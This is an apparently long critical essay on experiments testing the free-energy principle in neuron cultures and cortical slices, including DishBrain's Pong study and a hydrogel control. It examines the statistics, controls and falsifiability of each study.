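| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Blind source separation means recovering the sources from such a mixture without being told what they are or how they combine. A guest at a party does something similar when following one speaker while both ears pick up every voice. Finding the sources helps a learner reduce surprise. A model that treats the 32 electrodes as independent has an average surprisal of 22.2 nats per second, whereas one that includes the two sources and the correct mixture has about 10.4.

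Each session had 256 seconds of pulses and 244 seconds of rest, and 100 sessions took about 14 hours. Isomura and colleagues counted the spikes between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse. Earlier spikes mostly come from neurons that the pulse triggers directly, while later ones are mostly triggered through synapses, so counting them can show whether connections have changed. The 2023 study includes 30 experiments without drugs, 23 of them from the 2015 work.

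### How neurons came to prefer one source

Isomura and colleagues classed an electrode as preferring source 1 if it recorded over half a spike more, on average, when only source 1 was on than when only source 2 was on. A typical culture had 17 electrodes that preferred source 1, 15 that preferred source 2 and about 12 with no preference. During training, the neurons at electrodes with a preference responded increasingly strongly when their preferred source was on.

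Sorting the electrodes this way could create part of the trend, because the averages used for sorting covered all 100 sessions. Even if responses had drifted at random, electrodes that drifted towards source 1 would have been put in the source 1 group and would have seemed to learn. The 2015 study avoids this problem by also measuring selectivity at every usable electrode, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the spike counts for each source alone. An electrode averaging 3 spikes for source 1 and 1 for source 2 scores 1.30 nats. The average score rose with training in 23 cultures. It did not rise in four cultures that received a 50/50 mixture, which makes the two groups of electrodes equivalent, and it rose a lot in four that received the sources unmixed. Ten other cultures had ten training sessions followed by 18 to 24 hours without stimulation, and they kept part of their gain in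 selectivity.

The drug APV, which blocks the NMDA receptors that many synapses need for Hebbian strengthening, greatly reduced the learning. Selectivity still rose slightly in nine treated cultures, perhaps because the drug did not block every receptor or because inhibitory synapses can change without NMDA receptors. The reduced learning under APV and the 50/50 result together make it likely that the neurons' preferences came from lasting synaptic changes that depended on the structure of the input.

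In their work on stimulation avoidance, Masumori and colleagues suggested that cultures learn to ignore pulses they cannot stop. The cultures in this experiment could not stop any pulses, yet their responses to the preferred source grew, so the suggestion does not hold in every case. The long rests and the spread of pulses over 32 electrodes may explain the difference.

It is less certain that the neurons separated the sources. A neuron that only follows one nearby electrode in group 1 receives about three times as many pulses when only source 1 is on as when only source 2 is on, so it will prefer source 1 without combining information. In 2015, Isomura and colleagues looked for electrodes where the responses differed by more than this factor of three, and found 94 (13%) among the 716 with a preference. They accept that neurons at many of the other electrodes may have been following single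 electrodes.

Even 13% may be too high, because every session repeated the same sequence of pulses. Each source was on alone for about 64 seconds of the sequence, so an electrode in group 1 should deliver about 48 pulses during one of these periods and 16 during the other. By chance, some electrodes would deliver, for example, 51 and 13, a ratio of 3.9 instead of 3, and would do so in all 100 sessions. A neuron that followed one of these electrodes would pass the test. The number of recording electrodes that passed increased during training, but it would also increase if neurons came to follow their nearest stimulating electrode more closely.

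Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, reanalysed the same 23 cultures to test whether their responses were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. They first removed the part of each response that the pulses themselves explained, then looked for a growing response to the source. They found this growth with the true sources but not with randomised ones. The fixed sequence brought every input pattern back 100 times, although they say that no pattern ever repeats, so the neurons could have learned particular patterns. A final session with a new sequence from the same two sources would show whether they had learned more than that.

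### From recordings to a generative model

To connect these responses to free energy, Isomura and colleagues worked backwards from a simple model of the neurons:

1. They averaged the responses of the neurons that preferred each source, and scaled both averages to run from 0 to 1.
2. They treated the two averages as the activity of a two-unit network with 32 inputs.
3. They integrated the equation for the network's activity, which gives a cost that the activity reduces.
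4. They matched this cost, term by term, to the variational free energy of a generative model with two hidden sources.
5. They worked out how the connections would have to change to reduce the same cost.
6. They set the starting values from sessions 1 to 10, and ran the model forward to session 100.

For one unit with activity x, the activity equation is

rate of change of x ∝ −ln[x / (1 − x)] + I

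where I is the unit's net input, the weighted sum of the pulses plus a term for its firing threshold. Integrating the right-hand side and reversing the sign gives

cost = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − xI

The listener in the dark house shows why this can be read as free energy. After a noise, the odds that the cat is in are 0.9 to 0.1, and the logarithm of these odds is 2.20. A unit with a net input of 2.20 settles at an activity of 0.9, which matches the listener's belief. As its activity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its cost falls by 0.51, as the listener's free energy did. The unit's activity therefore corresponds to the belief that a source is on, its connections correspond to beliefs about how the sources produce pulses, and its threshold corresponds to the prior.

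The rule from step 5 combines Hebbian strengthening with a homeostatic part that weakens each connection in proportion to the unit's overall activity. In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) prove the equivalence for a wider class of networks. They rely on the complete class theorem, under which any admissible decision rule and cost function have some model and prior that make the decisions Bayes-optimal. They also assume that activity and plasticity reduce the same cost function, which may not hold in real neurons.

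### How demanding the forecast was

The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4% up to session 100. However, Isomura and colleagues did not measure any synapses. They calculated the "actual" strengths from the recorded responses, as the values at which their own plasticity rule would settle. They calculated the predicted strengths with the same formula, from the predicted responses to the same pulses.

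An error of 4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change would probably have scored below 4% too. Suppose that a group of neurons at first responds equally to both sources, and by session 100 responds only to source 1. The formula compares how often an electrode delivers a pulse when the neurons are active with how often it does so when they are inactive. These proportions start at 0.75 and 0.25 for every electrode. They end at 0.875 and 0.125 for the electrodes in group 1, and at 0.625 and 0.375 for those in group 2. The study's measure divides the squared error by the squared size of the actual values, which gives a forecast of no change an error of only 4.8%. Few of the real neurons became so selective, so the error for them would probably have been smaller.

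Isomura and colleagues also report that they could predict more than 80% of the responses in session 100. But their model received the actual pulses as input, and the 2015 study had found that a culture's total response was almost proportional to the number of pulses. A model without learning would therefore also predict much of the response. The forecast also depended partly on the later data, because the researchers used all 100 sessions to assign electrodes to groups. The model correctly predicted that the neurons would become more selective. To establish that it also predicted how much and how fast, the researchers would have to show that it was more accurate than simpler forecasts, such as no change or a continuation of the trend in the first ten sessions.

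### Excitability as a prior

If a neuron's threshold represents its prior, then a drug that changes how easily neurons fire should act like changing that prior. Isomura and colleagues gave six cultures bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, and seven cultures diazepam, which strengthens it. The average response was 3.7 spikes with bicuculline, 3.0 without drugs and 2.3 with diazepam. Both drugs made the neurons much less selective after training. In the simulated network, raising the prior probability of a source from 0.5 to 0.8, or lowering it to 0.2, likewise reduced selectivity.

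Hebbian learning would also produce this match, and is a simpler explanation. It needs activity that differs between the two sources. Neurons that fire in response to almost any input will strengthen connections from both groups of electrodes, and neurons that seldom fire will strengthen few connections.

Varying how often the sources are on, as well as the drug, would separate the two explanations. If each source is on 80% of the time, a prior of 0.8 is correct, so bicuculline should help the culture learn. If bicuculline instead harms learning by making neurons fire too much, the extra pulses should make the harm worse. The 2015 study did vary how often the sources were on, though without these drugs. Selectivity rose when they were on 25% or 75% of the time, and the change did not differ significantly from the change at 50%. The theory predicts worse learning at 25% and 75% if the culture's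 prior stays at 0.5, but the estimated prior could change with the sources. Isomura and colleagues estimate it from a culture's average response, which probably rises when the sources are on more often, so the result may not contradict the theory.

### What would have counted against the theory

Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that finding a Bayesian description of a network does not validate the free-energy principle, because such a description may always exist. *Neurons are potential statisticians*, a plain-language account of the 2022 proof by the researchers who wrote it, concludes that the principle can describe every neural network that minimises some cost function. *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) adds that arbitrarily chosen neural dynamics correspond to inference under a poor model with biased priors. On this account, whether a culture separates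 the sources depends on whether its prior is suitable, and the 2023 study attributes the failures under bicuculline and diazepam to unsuitable priors.

The earlier studies show that the free-energy principle can still hold when a more specific theory fails. Rao and Ballard's form of predictive coding needs neurons that signal errors. In 2015, Isomura and colleagues found that activity at 96% of electrodes was clearly correlated with a source, and activity at fewer than 2% with an error. They concluded that the cultures used a different kind of network, which also fits the principle. The simplest Hebbian rule failed too, because it predicted that connections between the two groups of neurons would strengthen, and they did not. A modified rule, in which learning was about a quarter as strong when both sources were on, fitted better. These revisions are reasonable, but they mean that the experiments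 tested particular networks and learning rules more than the principle.

The predictions about entropy were also flexible. The prediction in the 2015 study was that the entropy of the neurons' responses would rise with learning, and it did. Isomura and Friston predicted that the entropy of the neurons' beliefs would fall as the neurons became more confident. These predictions are compatible, since responses can vary more from second to second while each one indicates a source more clearly. But in almost half of the cultures, the entropy of beliefs later rose again, and Isomura and Friston interpreted this as a search for a simpler explanation, so either a rise or a fall in the entropy of beliefs could count as support.

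Some results would have counted against the assumption that activity and plasticity share a cost function. For example, the neurons in a drug-free culture might never have become selective despite an estimated prior close to 0.5, or the connections might have changed steadily in a way that raised the cost function. But the cost function and the free energy are the same function, so a plain description of the network, with its Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity, makes exactly the same predictions as the Bayesian one, and no measurement in this experiment could favour either description.

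The best defence of the Bayesian description is that it leaves the modeller fewer choices. Many Hebbian rules are possible, but once the activity equation is fixed, the shared cost determines the plasticity rule. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) makes a similar case for judging the principle by its simplicity and usefulness. Physicists cannot strictly falsify the principle of least action either, since they can find a quantity that almost any motion minimises. The essay's invented "Principle of Prime Action", under which that quantity must always be a prime number, is equally unfalsifiable but would presumably need far more complicated formulas. The essay adds that the free-energy principle applies only to systems that meet strict mathematical conditions, including a steady state, and that whether a brain comes close enough is an empirical question.

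Others disagree about how much this matters. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the principle unscientific and says that its supporters treat every outcome as evidence for it. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, considers both the praise and the criticism largely mistaken. The culture experiments support neither extreme. The network model made predictions that could have failed. In a summary by RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, Isomura said the results suggest that the principle is how biological neural networks organise themselves, but the model's success is weak grounds for that statement.

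### Cortical slices that learn an interval

In the source-separation studies, the sources changed independently every second, so one second's pulses carried no information about the next second's unless a culture could memorise the whole sequence. The neurons therefore had little chance to predict what would come next, although they may have inferred what was causing their input. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, nevertheless counts these studies as strong evidence for predictive processing.

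In *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, Liu and Buonomano (2025) tested prediction over time in slices of mouse cortex, which keep much of the cortex's local wiring, unlike cultures of separated cells. They used viruses to make one sparse set of neurons fire in response to red light and another in response to blue. Every 20 seconds for about 24 hours, they flashed red light for 440 milliseconds and blue light for 80. The blue light began 10 milliseconds after the red in some slices and 370 milliseconds after it in others.

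After training, flashing the red light alone produced activity that peaked after about 203 milliseconds in slices trained on the short interval and 648 milliseconds in those trained on the long one. Spontaneous bursts of activity also peaked earlier in the short-interval slices, 54 milliseconds after they began compared with 462. The slices had therefore learned something about when the blue light came, although they could not affect it and received no reward.

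The late peak could be a prediction of the blue light or an error signal caused by its absence. An error signal should shrink when the blue light arrives as expected. Seven of 28 neurons behaved this way, responding more to red alone than to red followed by blue, and the other 21 responded about equally to both. Liu and Buonomano think the seven signalled prediction errors. They doubt that the blue light simply inhibited these neurons, because the response to its absence came late, about 265 milliseconds after the light was due. But the blue light could still have triggered inhibition that cut off a later wave of activity. Flashing the blue light at an unexpected time would help test this, because an unexpected flash should not shrink an error signal in the same way.

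The mechanism need not involve errors. After training on the long interval, the neurons sensitive to red light tended to fire about 31 milliseconds before those sensitive to blue, even in spontaneous activity. Untrained slices showed almost no lag. Connections from red-sensitive neurons to their neighbours were also stronger than connections in the other direction, though this comparison rests on only 12 connections. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity could strengthen connections in the order that neurons fire, and so lead a network to replay a sequence. This plasticity would need intermediate activity to bridge 370 milliseconds, and Liu and Buonomano suspect that inhibitory synapses also have to change.

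### What passive learning implies for behaviour

The cultures and the slices both learned without any reward, so simple model-free reinforcement learning cannot fully explain what cortical neurons learn. The results do not rule out model-based reinforcement learning.

These experiments also don't show that neurons would act to make their input less surprising. In 2022, Isomura and colleagues extended their equivalence to action, using simulated networks that learned to get through mazes. A signal that arrives after an action changes the effect of recent Hebbian plasticity in these networks. Isomura and colleagues interpret this signal as risk, but it has much the same function as the reward prediction error in a three-factor rule. The same network could therefore be an example of either theory.

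A test with living neurons would have to let them choose their stimulation, much as DishBrain let its cultures affect a game. After 100 sessions with one mixture of sources, activity in one group of neurons could trigger ten seconds of that mixture, and activity in another group could trigger ten seconds of a new one with the same number of pulses but with the electrodes assigned to different groups. A culture that avoids surprise should come to favour the familiar mixture. A culture that learns only from reward or from the end of stimulation should have no preference, unless familiar patterns have become rewarding in themselves. A culture that minimises expected free energy might choose the new mixture at first, while it could still learn from it.

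## Neurons playing Pong with unpredictable stimulation as feedback

Isomura and colleagues' cultures received the same pulses whatever they did. In DishBrain, a system from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, the neurons' firing moved the paddle in a simplified game of Pong and so affected the stimulation that followed. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used it to test active inference in living cells. (By sentience they mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a usage that other researchers disputed.)

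They hypothesised that neurons act to keep their input predictable. If so, an experimenter should be able to train them without a reward, by making the input unpredictable after every mistake. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* that this seemed better than offering a reward because nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding, whereas the free-energy principle implies that surprise is aversive to all neurons.

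Nobody knows what a culture of neurons expects, either, but random pulses partly avoid that problem because, like the channel on the noisy television, they stay surprising however much the culture learns. Pulses that encode the ball's position may be just as surprising at first, but the culture could learn to predict them.

### How the neurons played

Each chip held about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos or about a million cells grown from human stem cells. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes, and the software recorded from 1,024 of them. Only eight could deliver independently controlled stimulation.

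The ball's vertical position relative to the paddle determined which of those eight electrodes delivered pulses. The pulse rate rose linearly as the ball approached, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall. Kagan and colleagues set the pulses at 75 millivolts to avoid forcing cells to fire before they were ready.

Of the 1,024 recording electrodes, 626 lay in the sensory area around the stimulation sites. The rest formed motor regions, some for moving the paddle up and others for moving it down. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in the "up" and "down" regions and moved the paddle in the direction with more activity. Most cultures were naturally more active on one side, which would have sent the paddle straight to an edge, so the software scaled the activity on both sides towards a target of 20 hertz. The layout was the same for every culture,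 and the software did not learn.

A stimulation pulse can look like a spike in an electrode's recording, and could then move the paddle without any neuron firing. The team's early method of screening out pulses failed, which they began to suspect during a pilot study in which an algorithm chose between motor layouts. They replaced it with software that ignored the motor recordings whenever it sent a pulse. Cultures had longer rallies in the last of three pilot studies than in the first two. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to the more detailed information the cultures received about the ball, but the motor layout and the screening had also changed, so the pilots can't isolate the effect of the information.

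The feedback depended on whether the paddle met the ball:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrodes | All eight together | Random sites among the eight |
| Timing | Regular, 100 hertz | Random, 5 hertz |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then 4 seconds of silence |
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| What follows | The ball continues on its course | A new ball sets off in a random direction |

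The signals sent after hits and misses differ in strength, length and rhythm as well as predictability. Kagan and colleagues expected the higher voltage used after misses to make cells fire whatever state they were in, and so to disrupt the culture more. A culture could therefore learn to avoid misses because the pulses were strong, whether or not they were predictable.

### Cultures against controls

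The main comparison covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. Mouse cells played 101 (nine cultures) and human cells 138 (11 cultures). The other 160 were controls. In 80 of these the chip held only growth medium, in 42 the neurons moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and in 38 a computer simulation moved the paddle with random noise.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the remaining 15 on three measures: the average number of hits per rally, missed serves (rallies that ended without a hit) and long rallies. Both mouse and human cultures improved on all three, and none of the controls did. In the later period, both types of culture also had more hits per rally than every control group.

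The other two measures gave less consistent results. Human cultures missed fewer serves than all the controls, but mouse cultures did not differ significantly from chips without cells. Mouse cultures had more long rallies than all the controls, whereas human cultures clearly beat only the simulation.

In the first five minutes, human cultures had fewer hits per rally than mouse cultures, cell-free chips and the simulation, and fewer long rallies than any control group. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells at first controlled the paddle badly or were exploring. Either way, part of the human cultures' improvement was recovery from a poor start, but not all of it, because they finished above the controls.

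More paddle movement does not explain the improvement. The simulated paddle moved further than any other but did no better than the other controls, and movement did not correlate significantly with rally length. Cultures with fewer missed serves tended to have more long rallies, which Kagan and colleagues take as evidence that the cultures weren't just leaving the paddle in a corner. Human kidney cells, which are not electrically active, showed no learning.

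The p-values are tiny, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the human cultures' gain in hits per rally. That value matches a test with 138 observations, so the analysis evidently treated every session as independent, although the sessions came from only 11 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another, which makes the evidence weaker than the p-value implies. Kagan and colleagues also did not randomise the experiments, and the people running them knew the conditions, although these were concealed where possible before the final analysis. The improvement in two species, with cells from different sources, is more reassuring than the small p-values.

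### The size of the improvement

A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, give the averages for a larger set of DishBrain sessions, 174 with human cells and 110 with mouse cells:

| Measure | Human, minutes 0–5 | Human, minutes 6–20 | Mouse, minutes 0–5 | Mouse, minutes 6–20 |
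| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits per rally | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Missed serves | 54% | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| Long rallies | 4.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 12.0% |

The cells "never got that good at Pong" (Michigan Public, 2022). Cultures of human neurons gained one hit in every five rallies, or about ten extra hits over the last 15 minutes of a session of around 70 rallies. Even then, they missed almost half of all serves.

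Human cultures made 20 more hits per 100 rallies than before. About five of these were returned serves, and the other 15 or so came later in the rally. One might expect a culture to improve on these later hits, because each serve sets off in a random direction, while a returned ball continues on its course.

Khajehnejad and colleagues also calculated the percentage improvement in each session, which averaged 82% for human cultures and 51% for mouse cultures. The group averages in the table rose by only 31% and 19%. Sessions that start badly can produce very large percentage improvements. If one session rises from 0.2 hits per rally to 0.6 and another falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the average stays at 0.6, but the average percentage improvement is 80%.

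Kagan and colleagues reported that human cells finished slightly but significantly ahead of mouse cells, and took this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. In the larger set, human and mouse cultures ended with the same number of hits per rally, and the mouse cultures had more long rallies. The human cultures improved more because they started lower.

Better play also reduced the cultures' exposure to random stimulation only slightly. Every rally ends in a miss, which brings four seconds of random stimulation. Estimating roughly from the length of a typical rally, the human cultures' improvement would have cut their time under random stimulation from about 25% of the session to about 23%. A learner could still respond to the difference between what follows a hit and what follows a miss, but if the cultures were minimising surprise, they were far from succeeding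 by the end of the session.

The improvement also did not clearly carry over from one day to the next, and cultures seemed to relearn the game in every session. Kagan and colleagues say this is to be expected because cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory. But some of Isomura and colleagues' cortical cultures retained part of their learning over a similar gap, so the type of cell can't be the whole explanation. The change during a Pong session may have been more temporary.

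### Noise, silence or no interruption

To find out whether the feedback mattered, Kagan and colleagues ran a second experiment with 486 sessions, normally three a day for three days. They compared three versions of the game:

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Hits per rally rose during the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulus | Regular burst on all eight electrodes | Random pulses, a pause, then a new ball in a random direction | Yes |
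| Silent | No burst | Silence for the same length of time, then a new ball in a random direction | No |
| No feedback | No burst | The ball bounces off the wall behind the paddle and play continues | No |

In all three, the eight electrodes kept signalling the ball's position during play. Because cultures differ in how well they play by chance, Kagan and colleagues compared each culture's score with its own score in sessions without stimulation.

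Only cultures in the stimulus condition improved over time. In minutes 6 to 20, they also had longer rallies than cultures in the other two conditions. The silent condition did better than the no-feedback condition, by a smaller margin. Cultures that received signals about the ball's position therefore did not improve unless they also received feedback when they missed.

In the no-feedback condition, moving the paddle still changed the stimulation, because the electrodes signalled the ball's position relative to the paddle. The neurons lacked an interruption that marked a miss. Kagan and colleagues call this condition open-loop, which isn't quite accurate. The paddle's effect on the stimulation makes the result more informative, because it suggests that some influence over the input is not enough for learning.

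The experiment can't show that the random pulses caused the improvement, because the silent condition removed both the random pulses after misses and the regular burst after hits. The burst might have caused it instead. Two more conditions would separate their effects, one with random pulses after misses and no burst after hits, and one with a burst after hits and silence after misses.

The advantage of silence over no feedback is harder to explain, because silence is very easy to predict. Kagan and colleagues point out that the next ball sets off in a random direction, so a miss leads to some uncertainty even in the silent condition, whereas a returned ball follows a predictable path. On this reading, the more unpredictable the consequence of a miss, the more the culture learns to avoid missing. If there are eight equally likely directions, for example, a restart has a surprisal of ln 8,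 or 2.08 nats. Twenty random pulses, each from one of eight electrodes, have 41.6 nats for their locations alone. With no feedback, the game continues uninterrupted and a miss adds no surprisal. Performance followed the same order, with random stimulation best, silence second and no feedback last.

The explanation fits the result, but the theory could have explained the opposite result almost as easily. If the silent cultures had learned to miss, one could have said that they were seeking a dark room, since each miss brought eight seconds of perfectly predictable silence and only one uncertain serve. To predict which would happen, an experimenter would need to know how much the surprise of the restart counts in the culture's model, relative to the predictable silence before it.

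Learning by stimulation avoidance predicts more firmly that silence after a miss should teach a culture to miss. But cultures that received silence did better than those with no interruption, which counts against the account, at least in its simplest form.

However, the silent cultures did not improve significantly during a session, so their advantage may not have come from learning. They had a break after every miss, while the no-feedback cultures received between 4 and 40 pulses a second for 20 minutes. Le Feber and colleagues noted that a culture's response usually weakens under frequent pulses, so the breaks may have kept the neurons responsive. The ball also takes a different course when it never restarts, which could make it easier or harder to hit by chance.

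### Entropy inside the culture

The hypothesis is about surprise, which hits and misses don't measure directly, so Kagan and colleagues looked for a sign of it in the neurons' activity. They predicted that the entropy of this activity would be lower while a culture was learning to play and would rise sharply after random stimulation.

They divided the chip into 18 clusters of 50 electrodes and time into windows of 100 milliseconds. If p is the probability that a window contains a spike, the entropy in bits is

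H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when the probability of a spike, p, is 0.5, and 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 or 0.9. They averaged the entropy over time and over all the clusters.

Both predictions seemed to hold. Entropy was lower during play than when the cultures received no stimulation, and it rose after the random pulses that followed a miss. It did not change at matching times in the sessions without stimulation. Entropy still rose after the pulses when Kagan and colleagues divided it by the number of spikes.

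In the silent condition, entropy also rose, to a higher level than with random stimulation. If this entropy measures surprise, silence was more surprising than random stimulation, yet random stimulation had the greater effect on the neurons' play. In the no-feedback condition, entropy did not change significantly when feedback would have come. It was higher than in the other two conditions before those moments and lower afterwards, although the paper's discussion mentions only that it was higher.

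Kagan and colleagues respond that the entropy of the neurons' activity does not exactly match the entropy of the stimulation, and that silence may not prompt learning in the same way. That is reasonable, but it weakens the results that matched the predictions just as much, because a culture's activity could vary when it predicts its input perfectly, or stay uniform when the input is a complete surprise.

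The pattern may instead reflect how much the neurons fired. Suppose that the pulses make a cluster fire in 90% of windows during play, and that this falls to 70% when the stimulation pauses. Entropy then rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. Dividing by the number of spikes makes this rise larger rather than correcting for it, because there are now fewer spikes. If clusters were usually this active, entropy would be low during play, higher after a miss and highest in silence, whatever the neurons had predicted. If they were much less active, a fall in firing would lower the entropy. Comparing the spike counts before and after each kind of feedback would test this explanation.

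Kagan and colleagues predicted a fall in entropy from the same principle that Isomura and colleagues had used in 2015 to predict a rise. Both could be right, because the two studies measured entropy differently and gave the cells different tasks. But a change in entropy is evidence for the principle only if the direction of the change can be derived from the principle. The Pong study also compared entropy during play with entropy at rest, which doesn't establish that entropy fell as play improved.

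Other recordings suggest that the game changed the cultures' activity. Firing in the sensory area and the motor regions was more closely correlated during play than at rest, and one set of motor regions was more often active without the other, as steering requires. The correlation between the two sets of motor regions also fell during the first five minutes and then levelled off, at about the time the cultures began to play better. This trend was very weak, with time accounting for only 1.3% of the variation. Stimulation alone could also make the sensory and motor areas fire together, so comparing play with rest isn't enough to determine how much of the change was learning.

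### Simulating the experiment

Kagan and colleagues call their results "interesting and supportive" but not conclusive. They say future experiments should include stimulation unconnected to the game and longer delays between the neurons' activity and its effect. They also call for work with an explicit generative model, since the Pong study never specified what the neurons were supposed to predict.

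Friston, Salvatori and colleagues simulated an agent playing Pong. The agent observed a court of 5 by 6 squares through 30 channels, each on or off. It could move its paddle left or right, or keep it still. Its model had 40 hidden states that followed one another in a loop, but did not initially specify what input each state would produce or that the agent controlled the paddle. After each miss, all 30 channels received random input.

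The agent missed every ball for the first 150 steps, then began to produce rallies of up to seven hits, all within about two minutes of simulated time. By then it had learned that the states that followed a miss did not predict what it would observe. If each channel is randomly on half of the time, the uncertainty in such a state is 30 × ln 2, or 20.8 nats. This is the ambiguity term in expected free energy, so the agent chose movements that kept it out of those states. On a wider, shallower court, where it had to start moving earlier, it learned about half as fast and never made more than four hits in a row.

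The simulation shows that avoiding ambiguity can be enough to produce something like Pong play, without any reward. It is weaker evidence about the cultures, because the agent began with a precise belief that its states came in a fixed order and a built-in way of comparing actions, and nobody knows whether a layer of cortical cells has anything equivalent. The agent also played much better than the cells, which averaged less than one hit per rally.

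Friston and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning can't explain the cultures' behaviour, because no one knows what the neurons find rewarding. But a reward could exist without anyone having identified it. The cells might find the regular burst rewarding, or the strong random pulses punishing. Even if predictability drives the behaviour, it can itself serve as a reward, as in SMiRL. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, an article on later work at Cortical Labs, describes the same feedback rule in these terms, with order as a reward and chaos as a punishment.

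In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, Isomura said it was not yet clear whether the neurons were acting to make their environment predictable or responding to some other aspect of the signals. He thought the next step should be to find out which kinds of stimuli matter. Some later work has had other aims. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), for example, screened many settings for sending information to cultures but used the same feedback procedure throughout.

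## Other explanations of the Pong result

In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a gel containing no cells to a version of Pong. Its play also improved, although it received no special signal after a hit or a miss. Improvement at Pong therefore does not by itself show that a material has learned from the consequences of its actions, and several explanations of the DishBrain result remain open.

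### A gel with a memory

The gel is polyacrylamide soaked in weak salt water. An electric field draws ions towards the electrodes, and the ions drag water with them, so the gel swells there. The ions gather fairly quickly but spread out much more slowly once the field is off, so the gel keeps a record of past stimulation. In Physics World's *Electro-active material learns to play Pong*, Strong adds that each further stimulation moves the ions less, because they have already gathered.

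Strong and colleagues first showed this memory without a game. They applied 20 volts to the gel and measured the current through a nearby pair of electrodes. This current rises with the concentration of ions. It jumped to 2 milliamps, then climbed to 2.4 as the ions gathered. It dropped when they removed the voltage, but went straight back to 2.4 when they restored it.

The game's court had six regions, each matched to a pair of electrodes that stimulated the gel while the ball was there. Three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom. A program fitted a curve through the three readings and put the paddle at the curve's peak. For example, readings of 0.4 at the bottom, 0.8 in the middle and 0.6 at the top put the paddle slightly above the middle. The stimulation attracts ions to the ball's position and the program moves the paddle towards the ions, so the paddle tends to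 go where the ball has been.

Over 21 runs, the gel's average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1. Its hit rate in the middle of the wall, where it had the most room to improve, rose from 50% to 60%. The gel played best after about 29 minutes, and then electrolysis broke it down. Its rallies lengthened by 19%, about as much as the mouse cultures' did in DishBrain, but the gel took much longer to improve. The scores themselves aren't comparable, because the games differ and the gel's paddle covered a third of the wall.

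In three controls, Strong and colleagues scrambled the positions of the sensors (in a simulation based on the recorded currents), scrambled the positions of the stimulating electrodes, or disconnected the stimulation. Rallies were much shorter from the start in all three. Play did not improve significantly in any of them, and it got worse with scrambled sensors.

These controls show that the gel needs accurate information about the ball, but they are less convincing evidence that it improves over time. The later period in the comparison, from 1,487 to 2,000 seconds, is centred on the moment when the gel played best with accurate information, and the same period was used for the controls. This favours the game with accurate information, so the reported p-value of 0.0004 probably overstates the evidence.

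The paper claims that the gel shows memory and adaptation, and leaves the comparison with theories of neural learning to future work. It states that the gel's goal comes from the rule that turns currents into paddle positions. The ions' movement does reduce free energy, but this is thermodynamic free energy, which depends on electric fields and concentrations. A gel can reduce it without having the probabilistic model that variational free energy requires.

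### What the gel implies about neurons

The closest DishBrain equivalent to the gel's game is the no-feedback condition, in which cultures received signals about the ball but no burst or noise. Those cultures did not improve, so a passive memory of where the ball had been cannot explain the improvement of the cultures that received feedback. DishBrain's paddle also had no built-in tendency to follow the ball, because Kagan and colleagues chose a layout of motor regions that avoided a direct link between the place they stimulated and the paddle's direction.

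Chips that held only growth medium did not improve either, so ions in the medium or changes in the electrodes probably did not cause the improvement. But the medium has no polymer network to hold ions in place, so this control does not test every kind of physical memory. The kidney cell control helps a little more, since kidney cells are living tissue but are not electrically active.

The gel does weaken one common argument for learning. Its play improved over time, and only when the information was accurate, even though it learned nothing from the consequences of a hit or miss. To show that a culture learns from consequences, an experimenter has to change the consequences while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

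### Sentience and learning

Most of the published dispute over DishBrain has concerned the word "sentient". Thirty researchers objected to the paper in a letter to *Neuron*, which had published it. In the letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), they defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists and questioned the paper's main claim, that a single layer of cortical neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior" in a simulated game.

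The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied overselling their work and said they had used "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. They explained that in writing on the free-energy principle, "surprise" means self-information, "beliefs" means probability distributions, and "sentient behaviour" means active inference. They noted that there are at least 71 definitions of intelligence and proposed that future papers include glossaries. They also conceded that their introduction had left out earlier studies that Balci and colleagues identified.

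The technical definition does not settle much. If sentient behaviour means active inference, a culture is sentient only if active inference is the right explanation of its play, which is the point in dispute. The original paper's definition requires only adaptive responses to sensory input, so it would fit almost any explanation and, on a generous reading, might even include the gel.

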